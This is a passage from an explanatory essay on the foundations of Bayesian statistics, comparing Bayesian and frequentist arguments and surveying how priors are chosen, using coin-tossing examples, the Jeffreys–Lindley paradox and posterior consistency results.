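Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) starts from preferences between actions, where an action assigns a consequence to each way the world might be. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) presents five axioms in this tradition. Under these axioms, people can compare simple gambles, and their preferences are transitive. If two actions differ only when some event occurs, the choice between them depends only on their consequences if it occurs. Standard events exist as units for measuring probability, and every other event is exactly as likely as some standard event. A person who satisfies the axioms therefore acts as if maximizing expected utility with some probability distribution, and updates that distribution by Bayes' theorem.

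The axiom of exact measurement is an idealization, since few people can say whether an event is as likely as a wheel landing on a 37% slice or a 38% slice. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged the assumption that preferences are consistent. In a version of his example with coins, many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on an untested coin, whether they are betting on heads or tails. No probabilities fit both preferences, because heads and tails on the untested coin would each need a probability below 0.5. Savage's defenders consider these preferences a mistake, while his critics consider them reasonable caution. The axioms don't determine what probability to assign to heads on the untested coin.

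### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald compared procedures by their risk, the average loss for each possible value of the parameter. A procedure is inadmissible if another has a risk that is never higher and is sometimes lower. Stein showed, for example, that the ordinary estimate of three or more normal means is inadmissible. A Bayes procedure has the lowest possible average risk under some prior.

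Suppose a coin is either fair or has θ = 0.75, and someone must guess which after 12 tosses. The table gives the error rates of four rules and the prior probabilities of bias that make each rule a Bayes procedure.

| Guess "biased" if | Error if fair | Error if biased | Prior probability of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first toss is heads | 50% | 25% | None |
| There are 8 or more heads | 19% | 16% | 38% to 65% |
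| There are 9 or more heads | 7% | 35% | 17% to 38% |
| Always | 100% | 0% | About 99.98% or more |

The first rule is inadmissible because waiting for 8 heads is better whichever coin it is. If we plot the two error rates of every possible rule against each other, including rules that choose at random between other rules, the points fill a convex region, and the admissible rules lie along its lower left edge. Each point on that edge has a straight line that touches the region there without crossing into it, and the line's slope corresponds to a prior for which the rule at that point is best.

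When the parameter has finitely many possible values, every admissible procedure is Bayes for some prior, and every Bayes procedure whose prior rules out no value is admissible. Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that this correspondence fails for parameters that can be any real number, unless further conditions hold. For example, given one measurement z of a normal mean, with error variance 1, and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, the Bayes estimate is zK/(K + 1), and its average squared error is K/(K + 1). The maximum likelihood estimate is z, and its average squared error is 1. It is admissible but not Bayes for any prior, although the Bayes estimates approach it as K grows. When estimating three or more means together, the measurements are still a limit of Bayes estimates but are inadmissible. *Admissible predictive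 density estimation* (2008) contains a similar theorem for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, in which every admissible procedure is a limit of Bayes procedures.

The larger objection, which applies even where the theorem holds exactly, is that a good procedure being Bayesian for some prior is no reason to trust the particular prior chosen. *On Experiments* (2025) concludes that Bayesian algorithms provide every rule a sensible decision maker should use. But they also provide the rule in the last row, which ignores the data. That rule is admissible because no other rule is always right when the coin is biased.

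### Steinhardt's objections and the replies

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who had once believed that Bayesian methods were optimal, made this point in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), a deliberately one-sided essay. He used "frequentist" for every non-Bayesian method. He granted that every undominated rule is Bayesian (he called such rules local optima), but wanted advice on finding a good one. One frequentist answer is the minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case risk. Of the four rules in the table, it is the one that waits for 8 heads. Steinhardt compared avoiding Dutch books to checking that no subset of a profitable trading program's trades loses money, and said he would rather spend the time making more profitable programs.

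He also compared the guarantees of the two kinds of method. Many frequentist methods guarantee an error close to that of the best candidate in a set. In online learning, where predictions come one at a time, this guarantee can hold however the data arise. The Bayesian guarantee of doing at least as well as any other method assumes that the data came from the prior, which he thought was rarely true. He thought that sharing likelihood ratios instead of posteriors does not remove the need for a prior, because any hypothesis has a rival that agrees with it on all the data so far but makes the opposite predictions from now on, and the likelihood ratio between the two is 1.

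Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replied that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge, not a toolbox, and that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He argued that a method that inherently allows Dutch books must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. This is a reasonable defence of an ideal, but it assumes the good prior knowledge that Steinhardt was asking how to get. Yudkowsky said that he understood the complete class theorem least of the arguments, and that he would change his mind only if someone refuted them all and offered a better alternative. Steinhardt answered that a tool can be extremely useful without being a universal standard.

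One commenter pointed out that Steinhardt had overstated the theorem by saying that every non-Bayesian method is strictly worse than some Bayesian one, and he changed the wording. Another objected that "local optimum" makes no sense here, because the theorem involves no notion of nearby rules, and that a single best rule, if there were one, would also be Bayesian. This is right but does not affect Steinhardt's main point, because we could know that the best rule is Bayesian without knowing which Bayesian rule it is.

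### Later exchanges on LessWrong

In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Adrià defended frequentism as the practice of studying how well a given algorithm performs. Daniel objected that some worlds are more likely than others and that we should want to do better in the likely ones. They agreed that Bayesianism strictly applies only when computation is unlimited, that frequentism describes algorithms people can run, and that neither approach yet gives enough guidance about which algorithms to use.

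*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a later post, asks why coherence should matter more than consistency or calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, say, events given a probability of 90% happen 90% of the time. Every coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, even one who is badly wrong. One commenter replied that a frequentist has no answer for a coin nobody has tested, whereas a Bayesian says 1/2. The post's author then derived 1/2 without a prior. If the forecast probability of heads is c and the coin might always land the same way, the worst squared error is the larger of c² and (1 − c)², and this is smallest when c = 1/2.

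In *vae's shortform*, vae examined Yudkowsky's claim that no other way of updating has a higher expected score, and noted that the claim does not concern accuracy because the expectation is over one's own prior. A forecaster who is sure that θ = 0.25 expects an average log loss of 0.81 bits per toss. If θ is really 0.75, the forecaster's average loss is 1.60 bits, compared with 1 bit for always predicting 0.5.

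### What a posterior offers in practice

A prior has practical advantages that do not depend on any of these theorems. After a single toss that lands heads, maximum likelihood gives a standard error of zero, whereas the posterior from a uniform prior has 95% of its probability between 0.16 and 0.99, a wide range because one toss provides little information. After the 12 tosses, the posterior mean is 10/14 and the 95% range is 0.46 to 0.91.

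The posterior also gives probabilities for hypotheses. With the uniform prior, for example, the probability that θ exceeds 0.6 is 83%. A standard frequentist test instead gives the probability that a fair coin produces 9 or more heads in 12 tosses, which is 7.3%. Daniel complained in the dialogue that scientists often misread such figures as probabilities of hypotheses, which suggests that they want those probabilities. Adrià agreed that the Bayesian numbers are more intuitive but regretted that they require a prior. The choice of prior can matter a great deal. Someone who initially gives the exactly fair coin a probability of one half, and spreads the other half uniformly over θ, ends with only a 56% probability that θ exceeds 0.5, compared with 95% under the uniform prior.

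Bayes' theorem is also a rule for combining evidence. Suppose a second person tosses the coin 8 more times and gets 3 heads. Using the first posterior as the new prior gives a mean of 13/22, or 0.59. Starting from the uniform prior with all 20 tosses gives the same mean, and the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Multiplying likelihoods combines the tosses too, but a prior can also bring in knowledge from other sources. For example, one commenter on Steinhardt's essay pointed out that a program reading scanned text can multiply the probability of an image given a letter by the probability of that letter at that point in an English sentence. Adrià worried that people would add up evidence for slightly different hypotheses as if the hypotheses were the same.

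Radford Neal, a statistician who developed Bayesian methods for neural networks, described his approach in the 2023 discussion. He chooses a model and a prior that express his beliefs, gathers data, and calculates the posterior. If the result does not make sense, he reconsiders the prior or the calculation. He reported that Bayesian methods of this kind outperform the alternatives on many small and moderate problems, but that close approximations are very difficult to compute for large image and language models. Revising a prior after seeing its results is not conditioning, so this practice departs from the rule that Lewis's argument defends. Neal considers an implausible result useful because it can show that the original prior did not express what he believed.

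## Ways to choose a prior when little is known

The arguments for using a prior don't establish which prior to use, so someone estimating the bias of an unfamiliar coin still has to choose one. Some statisticians derive the prior from the model, some base it on an expert's answers to their questions, and others work with many priors at once.

### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference says that alternatives are equally probable if we know no reason to favour any of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave it this name, though he criticised it. Each of n alternatives then has probability 1/n, so a prize behind one of three doors is behind any given door with probability 1/3, which hardly anyone disputes. For a continuous parameter, the principle seems to imply a flat density, such as the uniform prior on θ, a coin's probability of heads. Under this prior, Laplace's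 rule of succession gives the probability of another head after an unbroken run of heads.

Fisher complained that a density that is flat on one scale is not flat on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. A flat prior on side length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is shorter than half a foot. The same cubes have a face area below 1/4 of a square foot and a volume below 1/8 of a cubic foot, but a flat prior on area gives them a probability of 1/4, and a flat prior on volume gives 1/8.

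A finite list of alternatives causes trouble too, because someone has to decide what to count. Suppose each of two particles can be in either of two states. Counting the particles separately gives four arrangements, and indifference then gives a probability of 1/2 that both are in the same state. If swapping the particles makes no difference, there are three arrangements and the probability is 2/3. If the particles can never share a state, the probability is 0. Photons follow the second rule and electrons the third, which physicists could not have worked out from indifference alone.

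The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to save the principle by requiring equal probabilities for equivalent versions of a problem. For the cubes, a density proportional to 1/s, where s is the side length, keeps its form when we switch to area or volume. If the smallest cube has a side of 1/8 of a foot, this density gives a probability of 2/3 on all three scales. But the probability rises to 9/10 if the smallest side is 1/1024 of a foot. With no smallest size, the density has infinite total area, so it gives no answer.

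### Jeffreys' prior

Jeffreys' rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ).

Changing the scale from θ to φ multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)², and so multiplies its square root by |dθ/dφ|. A probability density changes by the same factor, so two people who apply the rule on different scales get the same prior.

For the coin, the prior density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))), which is the uniform prior on φ from Fisher's example. It gives 20% of its probability to values of θ between 0.9 and 1 but only 6% to values between 0.5 and 0.6. Bernardo (2009), in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"*, mentions the statistician Dennis Lindley's intuitive interpretation that the prior gives equal probability to regions that data can distinguish equally well. A given number of tosses distinguishes 0.98 from 0.99 more easily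 than 0.50 from 0.51, because the standard error is smaller near 0 and 1.

Bernardo considers the Jeffreys prior the standard objective prior for regular problems with one continuous parameter. One reason is that a range with 95% posterior probability under this prior also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The prior also appears in large-sample approximations to normalized maximum likelihood.

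With several parameters, Jeffreys' rule uses the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, and the results can be poor. Suppose someone weighs an object twice, with an unknown standard deviation σ, and the readings differ by 1 gram. The rule gives the prior 1/σ², and the 95% range for the weight extends 1.5 grams either side of the midpoint. Ranges calculated this way contain the true weight only about 80% of the time. The prior 1/σ gives a range of 6.4 grams either side, and ranges calculated from it contain the true weight 95% of the time. In Neyman and Scott's problem of N objects weighed twice each, Jeffreys' rule gives 1/σ^(N+1), and as N grows the posterior settles on half the true variance, as the maximum likelihood estimate does.

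*Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives the example of a table with 1,000 cells but only three observations, two in one cell and one in another. Jeffreys' prior acts like an extra half observation in every cell, so the two cells that hold all the data have a combined probability of 4/503, or about 0.8%. A uniform prior acts like one extra observation in every cell and gives them about 0.5%. Berger and colleagues know of no problem with several parameters in which they would recommend Jeffreys' rule. Jeffreys himself departed from it in nearly all such examples.

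### Reference priors

In 1979 Bernardo proposed looking for the prior that lets the data contribute most. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) defines a reference prior as the one that maximizes the expected gain of information from a sample. The gain is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over the possible data x:

∫ p(x) D(p(θ | x) ‖ p(θ)) dx.

For a single toss, the prior that gives the largest information gain puts half its probability on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. The toss then reveals θ and provides one bit, compared with 0.44 bits for Jeffreys' prior and 0.28 for the uniform prior. But a prior that allows only two-headed and two-tailed coins does not express ignorance well, so Bernardo's definition is based on unlimited repetitions of the experiment. In that limit the reference prior for the coin is Jeffreys' prior, as it is for regular one-parameter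 problems generally.

With several parameters, the reference prior depends on which quantity one wants to know. An example that goes back to Stein shows why. Each of 1,000 unknown means is measured once, with error variance 1. A flat prior, which is also Jeffreys' prior here, gives a sensible posterior for each mean but not for the average of their squares. If all the true means are 0, the posterior for this average is about 2.0, give or take 0.08, although the true value is 0. Measurement error adds about 1 to the average square of the measurements. The posterior uncertainty adds another 1, whereas the right correction is to subtract 1.

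Changing the prior with the question has its own drawback, because the answers may not be consistent with one another. In the table with 1,000 cells, the reference prior for a chosen cell gives it a posterior mean of (x + ½)/(n + 1), where x is the number of observations in that cell and n = 3 is the total. This is 0.625 for the cell with two observations, 0.375 for the cell with one, and 0.125 for each empty cell. The 1,000 posterior means add up to 125.75 instead of 1. Someone who used them as prices for tickets that each pay $1 if the next observation falls in a given cell would spend $125.75 on the full set and receive exactly $1.

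Berger and colleagues therefore look for a single compromise prior. For a table with m cells, they recommend adding the equivalent of 1/m of an observation to each cell. Here that gives estimated probabilities of about 0.5 and 0.25 for the two occupied cells and 1/4000 for each empty one. They also consider estimating the amount to add from the data, much as one can learn a prior from many sources.

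### Maximum entropy

Jaynes proposed another rule for when a definite fact about a distribution is known, such as its average, but not the whole distribution. Among the distributions that fit the known facts, the rule selects the one with the largest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is larger the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With a finite list of possibilities and no further facts, the rule gives each possibility the same probability, as the principle of indifference does.

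Jaynes's example was a die whose rolls average 4.5 instead of a fair die's 3.5. Maximizing entropy under this constraint makes the probability of face i proportional to e^(λi), and λ must be about 0.37 to give an average of 4.5. The probabilities of the faces from 1 to 6 are then 5.4%, 7.9%, 11.4%, 16.5%, 24.0% and 34.7%. The calculation treats 4.5 as exact and gives no error bars. If 4.5 is only the average of ten rolls, the die may well be fair, since ten rolls of a fair die average at least 4.5 about 4% of the time.

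The maximum entropy prior also depends on how one lists the possibilities. Someone who records only whether a die shows a six would give a six probability 1/2 instead of 1/6. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) treats this as another form of the cube factory problem, and considers it serious only where there is no natural list of outcomes. Knowledge of the physics sometimes supplies such a list. Someone with an earlier distribution Q can instead choose the P that meets the constraints and has the smallest KL divergence from Q, but that requires a prior to begin with. No uniform distribution exists over all the whole numbers, so maximum entropy gives no answer there without a constraint. Requiring an average of 1 gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for 0, 1, 2 and upwards, but no general theory determines which constraint to impose.

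### Improper priors

A prior with infinite total area is improper. The density 1/s for cubes with no smallest size is improper, and so is a flat density over all real numbers. If that flat density has height c, no value of c makes the area 1. Estimation usually works anyway because c cancels:

p(μ | z) = c p(z | μ) / ∫ c p(z | μ) dμ.

For one measurement z with error variance 1, a flat prior gives a normal posterior with mean z and variance 1. Normal priors with mean 0 give posteriors that approach this one as the prior variance grows. Improper priors are usually justified by such limits, since *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009) points out that using Bayes' theorem with them is "not obviously justifiable". The theorem can also give a result that is not a valid probability distribution. For example, a prior that adds nothing to any cell of the large table gives a posterior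 with infinite area whenever a cell is empty.

In a comparison of two models, the constant c in a flat prior cancels only if the parameter appears in both models with the same prior. Suppose z = 2.5, and one model sets μ to exactly 0 while the other gives it the flat prior p(μ) = c. The first model gives the measurement a density of 0.0175. The second has a marginal likelihood of ∫ c p(z | μ) dμ = c, so the Bayes factor against μ = 0 is c/0.0175, or about 57c. With c = 1 this is strong evidence against zero, and with c = 0.01 it slightly favours zero, but nothing determines c.

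A wide normal prior has a definite constant, but the Bayes factor then depends on the width.

| Prior standard deviation of μ | Posterior mean of μ | Bayes factor against μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 0.023 |

The estimate hardly moves as the prior's standard deviation increases beyond 10, while the Bayes factor falls a hundredfold. Berger and colleagues consider wide proper priors more dangerous than flat ones. When a flat prior leads to an infinite posterior, the computation usually fails and the analyst notices, but a wide proper prior gives an answer that looks normal and depends on an arbitrary width.

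Jeffreys used a proper prior of a particular shape for testing, which Bernardo finds ad hoc. Bernardo prefers to keep the flat prior and calculate the posterior average of the KL divergence, in natural logarithms, between the true distribution and the one with μ = 0. This average is ½(1 + z²), or 3.6 for z = 2.5. He suggests rejecting μ = 0 when the average exceeds log 100, about 4.6, so this measurement would not be enough. The method avoids the flat prior's arbitrary constant but does not give a probability that μ is exactly 0.

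### Asking people who know

Elicitation means turning a person's knowledge into a prior. Suppose a coin expert expects θ to be around 0.5 and is 90% sure it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A density proportional to θ³²(1 − θ)³² fits these answers and has the same effect as 66 earlier tosses, half of them heads. After the 12 new tosses, the posterior mean is 42/78, or 0.54.

Many other densities fit the same answers, and some put much more probability on heavily biased coins. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that a prior makes infinitely many probability statements and that nobody can elicit them all in the time available. Analysts therefore use "functioning" priors that approximate their beliefs, and their conclusions are meaningful only if a prior that matched those beliefs exactly would have led to similar ones.

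People also struggle to set priors on parameters, whether or not they have experience with Bayesian analysis, according to earlier studies cited in *PriorWeaver* (2025). With the software that paper describes, analysts build a data set that looks typical to them, and the software derives a prior from it. Describing typical tosses is easier than describing θ, but analysts must still trust the way the software converts the tosses into a prior.

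### Sets of priors

Someone unwilling to pick one prior can use robust Bayesian analysis, which updates every prior in a set and reports the range of results. For the coin, suppose we give the uniform prior 90% of the weight and let the other 10% follow any distribution. The posterior probability that θ exceeds 0.5 then lies between 89% and 97%, compared with 95% for the uniform prior alone.

One could represent complete ignorance with the set of all priors, but then no amount of data would narrow the range of probabilities. Suppose the coin is either fair or has θ = 0.75, so the likelihood ratio is 4.8 in favour of bias. Prior probabilities of bias from 10% to 90% become posterior probabilities from 35% to 98%. But a range from 0 to 1 stays at 0 to 1, because multiplying the odds by 4.8, or by any other finite number, leaves the endpoints unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's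 *Imprecise Probabilities* calls this belief inertia and reports the statistician Peter Walley's reply that such priors are trivial models that nobody should expect to be useful in practice.

Walley's own proposal, the imprecise Dirichlet model, uses a smaller set. Each prior in it counts as s imaginary observations, and the set includes every way of dividing them among the outcomes. The probability of heads after h heads in n tosses then ranges from h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s). With the usual s = 2, this is 0 to 1 before any tosses and 0.64 to 0.79 after 9 heads in 12. The number of possible outcomes doesn't affect the range, so the cell with two of the three observations has a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 whether the table has 10 cells or 1,000. The choice of s is disputable. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes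 that with s = 2 the model learns too fast when an event has never occurred.

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, found a more serious weakness. Suppose the person recording the tosses misreads one in a million. Under a prior that is almost certain that θ is 1, the three tails can then be put down to misreadings. Three misreadings are very improbable, but the set contains priors extreme enough to favour that explanation anyway, so the range for the next toss is 0 to 1 again. With a single ordinary prior, such a small error rate would hardly matter. Piatti and colleagues conclude that realistic models of weak belief must assume more than Walley's does. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that this failure to learn from data, called inertia, is no problem for a large class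 of imprecise beliefs, though one must still decide which class to adopt.

Wide ranges also complicate decisions. Suppose bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If the probability of heads could be anything, each bet has an expected value between −$10 and $15, so refusing it seems permissible. But someone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of $5. The philosopher Adam Elga argued from a case like this that probabilities should be precise, but critics found decision rules for sets of priors that forbid refusing both bets, and he acknowledged the point.

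### Defaults, opinions and current practice

Objective Bayesians want the prior to follow from the model, so that two analysts with the same data reach the same answer. Subjective Bayesians such as de Finetti and Savage regard a prior as someone's opinion, which no formula can supply. Critics of the principle of indifference say it extracts information from ignorance, and its defenders answer that assigning unequal probabilities would mean claiming knowledge nobody has. This defence is weak when several scales or lists of possibilities are equally natural, as with the cubes. But a shared default is valuable even if it doesn't represent ignorance, and good coverage is a reason to use Jeffreys' prior for a single parameter.

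According to Sosa and colleagues, a prior may reflect personal beliefs, expert elicitation, historical information or intentionally vague assumptions. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025), a guide to the statistics program JASP, describes default priors that experienced users can replace. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) suggests basing priors on earlier studies or expert opinion where possible and otherwise using weakly informative priors, which are broad but scaled to plausible effect sizes. It does not generally recommend noninformative priors.

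*bayprior* (2026), which presents software for clinical trials, reports that analysts often choose priors informally and justify them in prose afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance asks trial sponsors to show that their conclusions hold under other reasonable priors. Such checks are harder for machine learning models with thousands or millions of parameters. *Parsimonious Inference* (Duersch and Catanach, 2021) finds standard priors acceptable for simple models with plenty of data. For other cases, it proposes weighting priors by the length of their descriptions, an idea related to Solomonoff's universal prior.

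A check of this kind for the 12 tosses looks like this.

| Prior | Posterior mean of θ | Probability that θ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.71 | 95% |
| Jeffreys' | 0.73 | 96% |
| Expert's, equivalent to 66 tosses | 0.54 | 75% |
| Half on an exactly fair coin, half uniform | 0.63 | 56% |

The two formal rules agree closely, so an analyst who tried only those would have reported that the choice of prior hardly mattered.

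## When data overrule the prior and when they do not

The four priors for the coin led to different answers after 12 tosses, but such disagreements usually fade as data accumulate. Beta distributions show how quickly. A Beta(a, b) prior has density proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1), and after h heads and t tails the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t), with mean (a + h)/(a + b + h + t). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. Beta(50, 50) suits someone confident that the coin is nearly fair, and it carries as much weight as 100 earlier tosses.

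| Data | Posterior mean, Beta(1, 1) | Posterior mean, Beta(50, 50) | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 heads in 12 | 0.714 | 0.527 | 1.5 |
| 900 heads in 1,200 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 1.5 |
| 90,000 heads in 120,000 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.16 |

After 1,200 tosses the two means are close, but the standard error has shrunk as much as the gap between them has. Someone who needs only a rough value of θ can ignore the prior by then, but a trustworthy 95% range requires more tosses.

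### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The general result bears the names of Sergei Bernstein and Richard von Mises. Suppose the model has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true distribution, with parameter value θ₀, and suppose the prior density is continuous and positive at θ₀. Under the same kind of smoothness conditions that maximum likelihood needs, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂, with variance 1/(nI(θ₀)):

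sup_A | P(θ ∈ A | x₁, …, xₙ) − N(θ̂, 1/(nI(θ₀)))(A) | → 0.

The expression on the left is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set A of parameter values. Jewson explains that Bayesian ranges therefore become confidence intervals, so a 95% range contains the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

The reason is that the log posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log prior, and only the log-likelihood grows with n. Near its peak the log-likelihood is roughly −½nI(θ₀)(θ − θ̂)² plus a constant, so the likelihood has the shape of a normal density with the variance above. The prior matters only if it changes noticeably across that peak. At θ = 0.75, the Beta(50, 50) density falls by a factor of about 5 over one standard error when n is 1,200, but by only 15% when n is 120,000.

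Data cannot overrule a prior that excludes the true value. Someone whose prior is uniform from 0 to 0.6 and who then sees 900 heads in 1,200 tosses will have more than 99.9% of the posterior between 0.59 and 0.6, and no further data can move it past 0.6. If the model is wrong, the posterior still converges, but generally with the wrong width. Lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research give another exception, a series where each value is ρ times the previous one plus noise. A normal prior on ρ leads to a normal posterior, but if ρ is exactly 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is not normally distributed even in large samples, so Bayesian ranges and confidence intervals differ.

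### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The agreement can fail when we compare models, even for a single proportion. In one city, 49,581 of 98,451 births were boys, a proportion of 0.5036. If boys and girls were equally likely, the expected number of boys would be 49,225.5 with a standard deviation of 156.9, so the observed number is 2.27 standard deviations above that number. Under the same assumption, a result at least this far from half in either direction has a probability of 0.023. At the usual 5% level, a frequentist rejects the null hypothesis that θ, the probability that a birth is a boy, is exactly 0.5.

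A Bayesian might give the null a prior probability of one half and spread the other half uniformly over θ from 0 to 1. The Bayes factor is then 19 in favour of the null, whose posterior probability rises to 0.95. Harold Jeffreys discussed this kind of conflict in his 1939 textbook, and Dennis Lindley called it a paradox in 1957.

The Bayes factor compares the null's likelihood with the likelihood averaged over the whole range from 0 to 1. At its peak the likelihood is 13 times the null's, but it is high only within a few thousandths of 0.5036. The area under the curve equals that of a rectangle with the peak's height and a width of 0.004, so the average is 13 × 0.004 = 0.052 times the null's likelihood, or about 1/19. A prior that puts less probability on values such as 0.2 or 0.9 gives a different result.

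| Alternative to θ = 0.5 | Bayes factor for the null | Posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 19 | 0.95 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| Uniform from 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Exactly 0.5036 | 0.077 | 0.07 |

The last row is a limit rather than a usable prior, since it takes its value from the data. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply to any of these comparisons, because a prior with half its probability on a single point does not have a continuous density there. Under a plain uniform prior the disagreement disappears, and the posterior probability that θ is at most 0.5 is 0.012, the same as the one-sided p-value.

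With the uniform alternative and a result exactly 2.27 standard deviations from half, the Bayes factor for the null grows with the square root of the sample size, from 1.9 for 1,000 births to 61 for a million. But if the difference is real, its distance from half in standard deviations also tends to grow with the sample. If the proportion of boys remained 0.5036 in ten times as many births, the Bayes factor would be about 180 million against the null. The prior's width still changes the Bayes factor by the same multiple at any sample size, as it did for the wide normal priors, but that multiple hardly matters when the evidence is this strong.

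Bayesians can reply that the alternative was badly chosen, and that an analyst should spread its probability over differences that might plausibly occur. They can also question the lump of prior probability on exactly 0.5. Worldwide, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, a proportion of 0.512, so nobody who knew this would put half their probability on 0.5. A lump makes more sense when a theory predicts an exact value. Frequentists could use a stricter significance level as samples grow, and Lindley granted that theory does not justify a fixed one. With a threshold of 1/√n, which is 0.0032 for these births, the result would not be significant.

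### Posteriors that settle on the wrong distribution

A model with infinitely many parameters can mislead a Bayesian even when the prior includes distributions arbitrarily close to the truth. David Freedman published examples in the 1960s. In a simple case, a device produces whole numbers, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. The prior gives half its weight to a wrong distribution W, with W(x) = ¼(¾)^(x−1), and divides the other half among T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, where T_k is the true distribution cut off after k. T₂₀ is almost exactly right, since numbers above 20 turn up less than once in a million draws. But the weight on T_k falls extremely fast as k increases, in proportion to 2^(−3^k).

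On average, each observation gives the true distribution an advantage of 0.415 bits over W, so after 1,000 observations the advantage is about 415 bits. By then the largest number seen is typically around 10, which rules out T₁ to T₉. T₁₀ fits the data very well, but its prior weight was about 2^(−59,049), and 415 bits cannot make up for that. More data make this worse, because larger numbers appear and rule out more of the T distributions, so the posterior probability of W approaches 1.

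Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, someone who believes their prior should be certain that the posterior will converge to the truth. The example does not contradict him, because its prior gives the exact true distribution a probability of zero. In models with a few parameters, the values that Doob's theorem does not cover are usually negligible. Freedman showed in 1965 that with infinitely many parameters, the posterior does not converge to the truth for most combinations of prior and truth. "Most" here has a topological meaning, and it counts many priors that nobody would use. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, writes that Bayes procedures are consistent "only on their own terms".

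Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that excludes such cases. The posterior concentrates around the truth if the prior gives positive weight to the distributions within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small, and if it is possible in principle to distinguish the truth from distributions unlike it using data. The prior in the example fails the first requirement because every T_k gives probability zero to some numbers that the device produces, so its divergence is infinite. Replacing the T distributions with all those of the form θ(1 − θ)^(x−1), under a uniform prior on θ, fixes the problem.

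Persi Diaconis and Freedman found in 1986 that a widely used prior, the Dirichlet process, could also fail. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Methods*, Thomas Ferguson invented it in 1973, and it is the most common prior over whole distributions. It works like a supply of imaginary observations from a guessed distribution, which real observations gradually outnumber. It is consistent when used to estimate a distribution directly.

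Diaconis and Freedman used a Dirichlet process prior to estimate the centre of a set of measurements whose errors follow an unknown symmetric distribution. They based the prior for the errors on the Cauchy distribution, which describes where Fisher's random lines hit the wall. When no two measurements are the same, the posterior for the centre behaves much as if the errors really were Cauchy. Suppose the true centre is 0 and each error is very close to either +2 or −2, with equal probability. The Cauchy likelihood is then highest at 1.73 and −1.73. After 100 evenly balanced measurements, it is 5 billion times higher at those two points than at 0. Small imbalances between positive and negative errors determine which of the two has the higher likelihood, so the posterior keeps switching between them, each time putting nearly all its probability near a wrong value. The ordinary average of the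 measurements would converge to 0.

The usual advice is to choose priors for which theorems guarantee consistency. A Dirichlet process gives all its probability to discrete distributions, so a natural repair is to smooth its draws into continuous densities. Consistency theorems now cover many nonparametric priors, and some also show how fast the posterior converges to the truth. But the analyst is then choosing a prior partly for its performance over repeated samples, which is a frequentist standard.

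### Many parameters and strong opinions about their sum

Ritov thinks the problem also affects models with a large but finite number of parameters, because priors that look modest for each parameter can be very informative about all of them together. Suppose 10,000 unknown quantities each have an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and each is measured once with a standard error of 1. If every true value is 0.1, one prior standard deviation above the mean, the total is 1,000. The measurements will sum to about 1,000, with a standard error of 100. The posterior for the total, however, has a mean of about 10 and a standard deviation of about 10.

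Suppose a prior treats 10,000 quantities as independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. It puts almost all its probability on totals within a few dozen of 0, because the independent values mostly cancel out. Moving each quantity's prior mean from 0 to 0.01 hardly changes the prior for any single quantity, but it moves the expected total to 100, ten standard deviations away. Two people with nearly the same beliefs about each quantity can therefore hold almost incompatible beliefs about the total.

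One remedy is to give the quantities a common mean that is itself unknown. Ritov accepts that Bayesian methods can do well in such problems, but says the successful priors are technical devices designed with the frequentist analysis in mind, not expressions of belief. That objection is too harsh for this example, because someone who knows little about 10,000 similar quantities may well believe that they share an unknown mean. The objection is more persuasive when the prior that works depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate, because beliefs should not depend on that choice.

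### Ignoring known sampling probabilities

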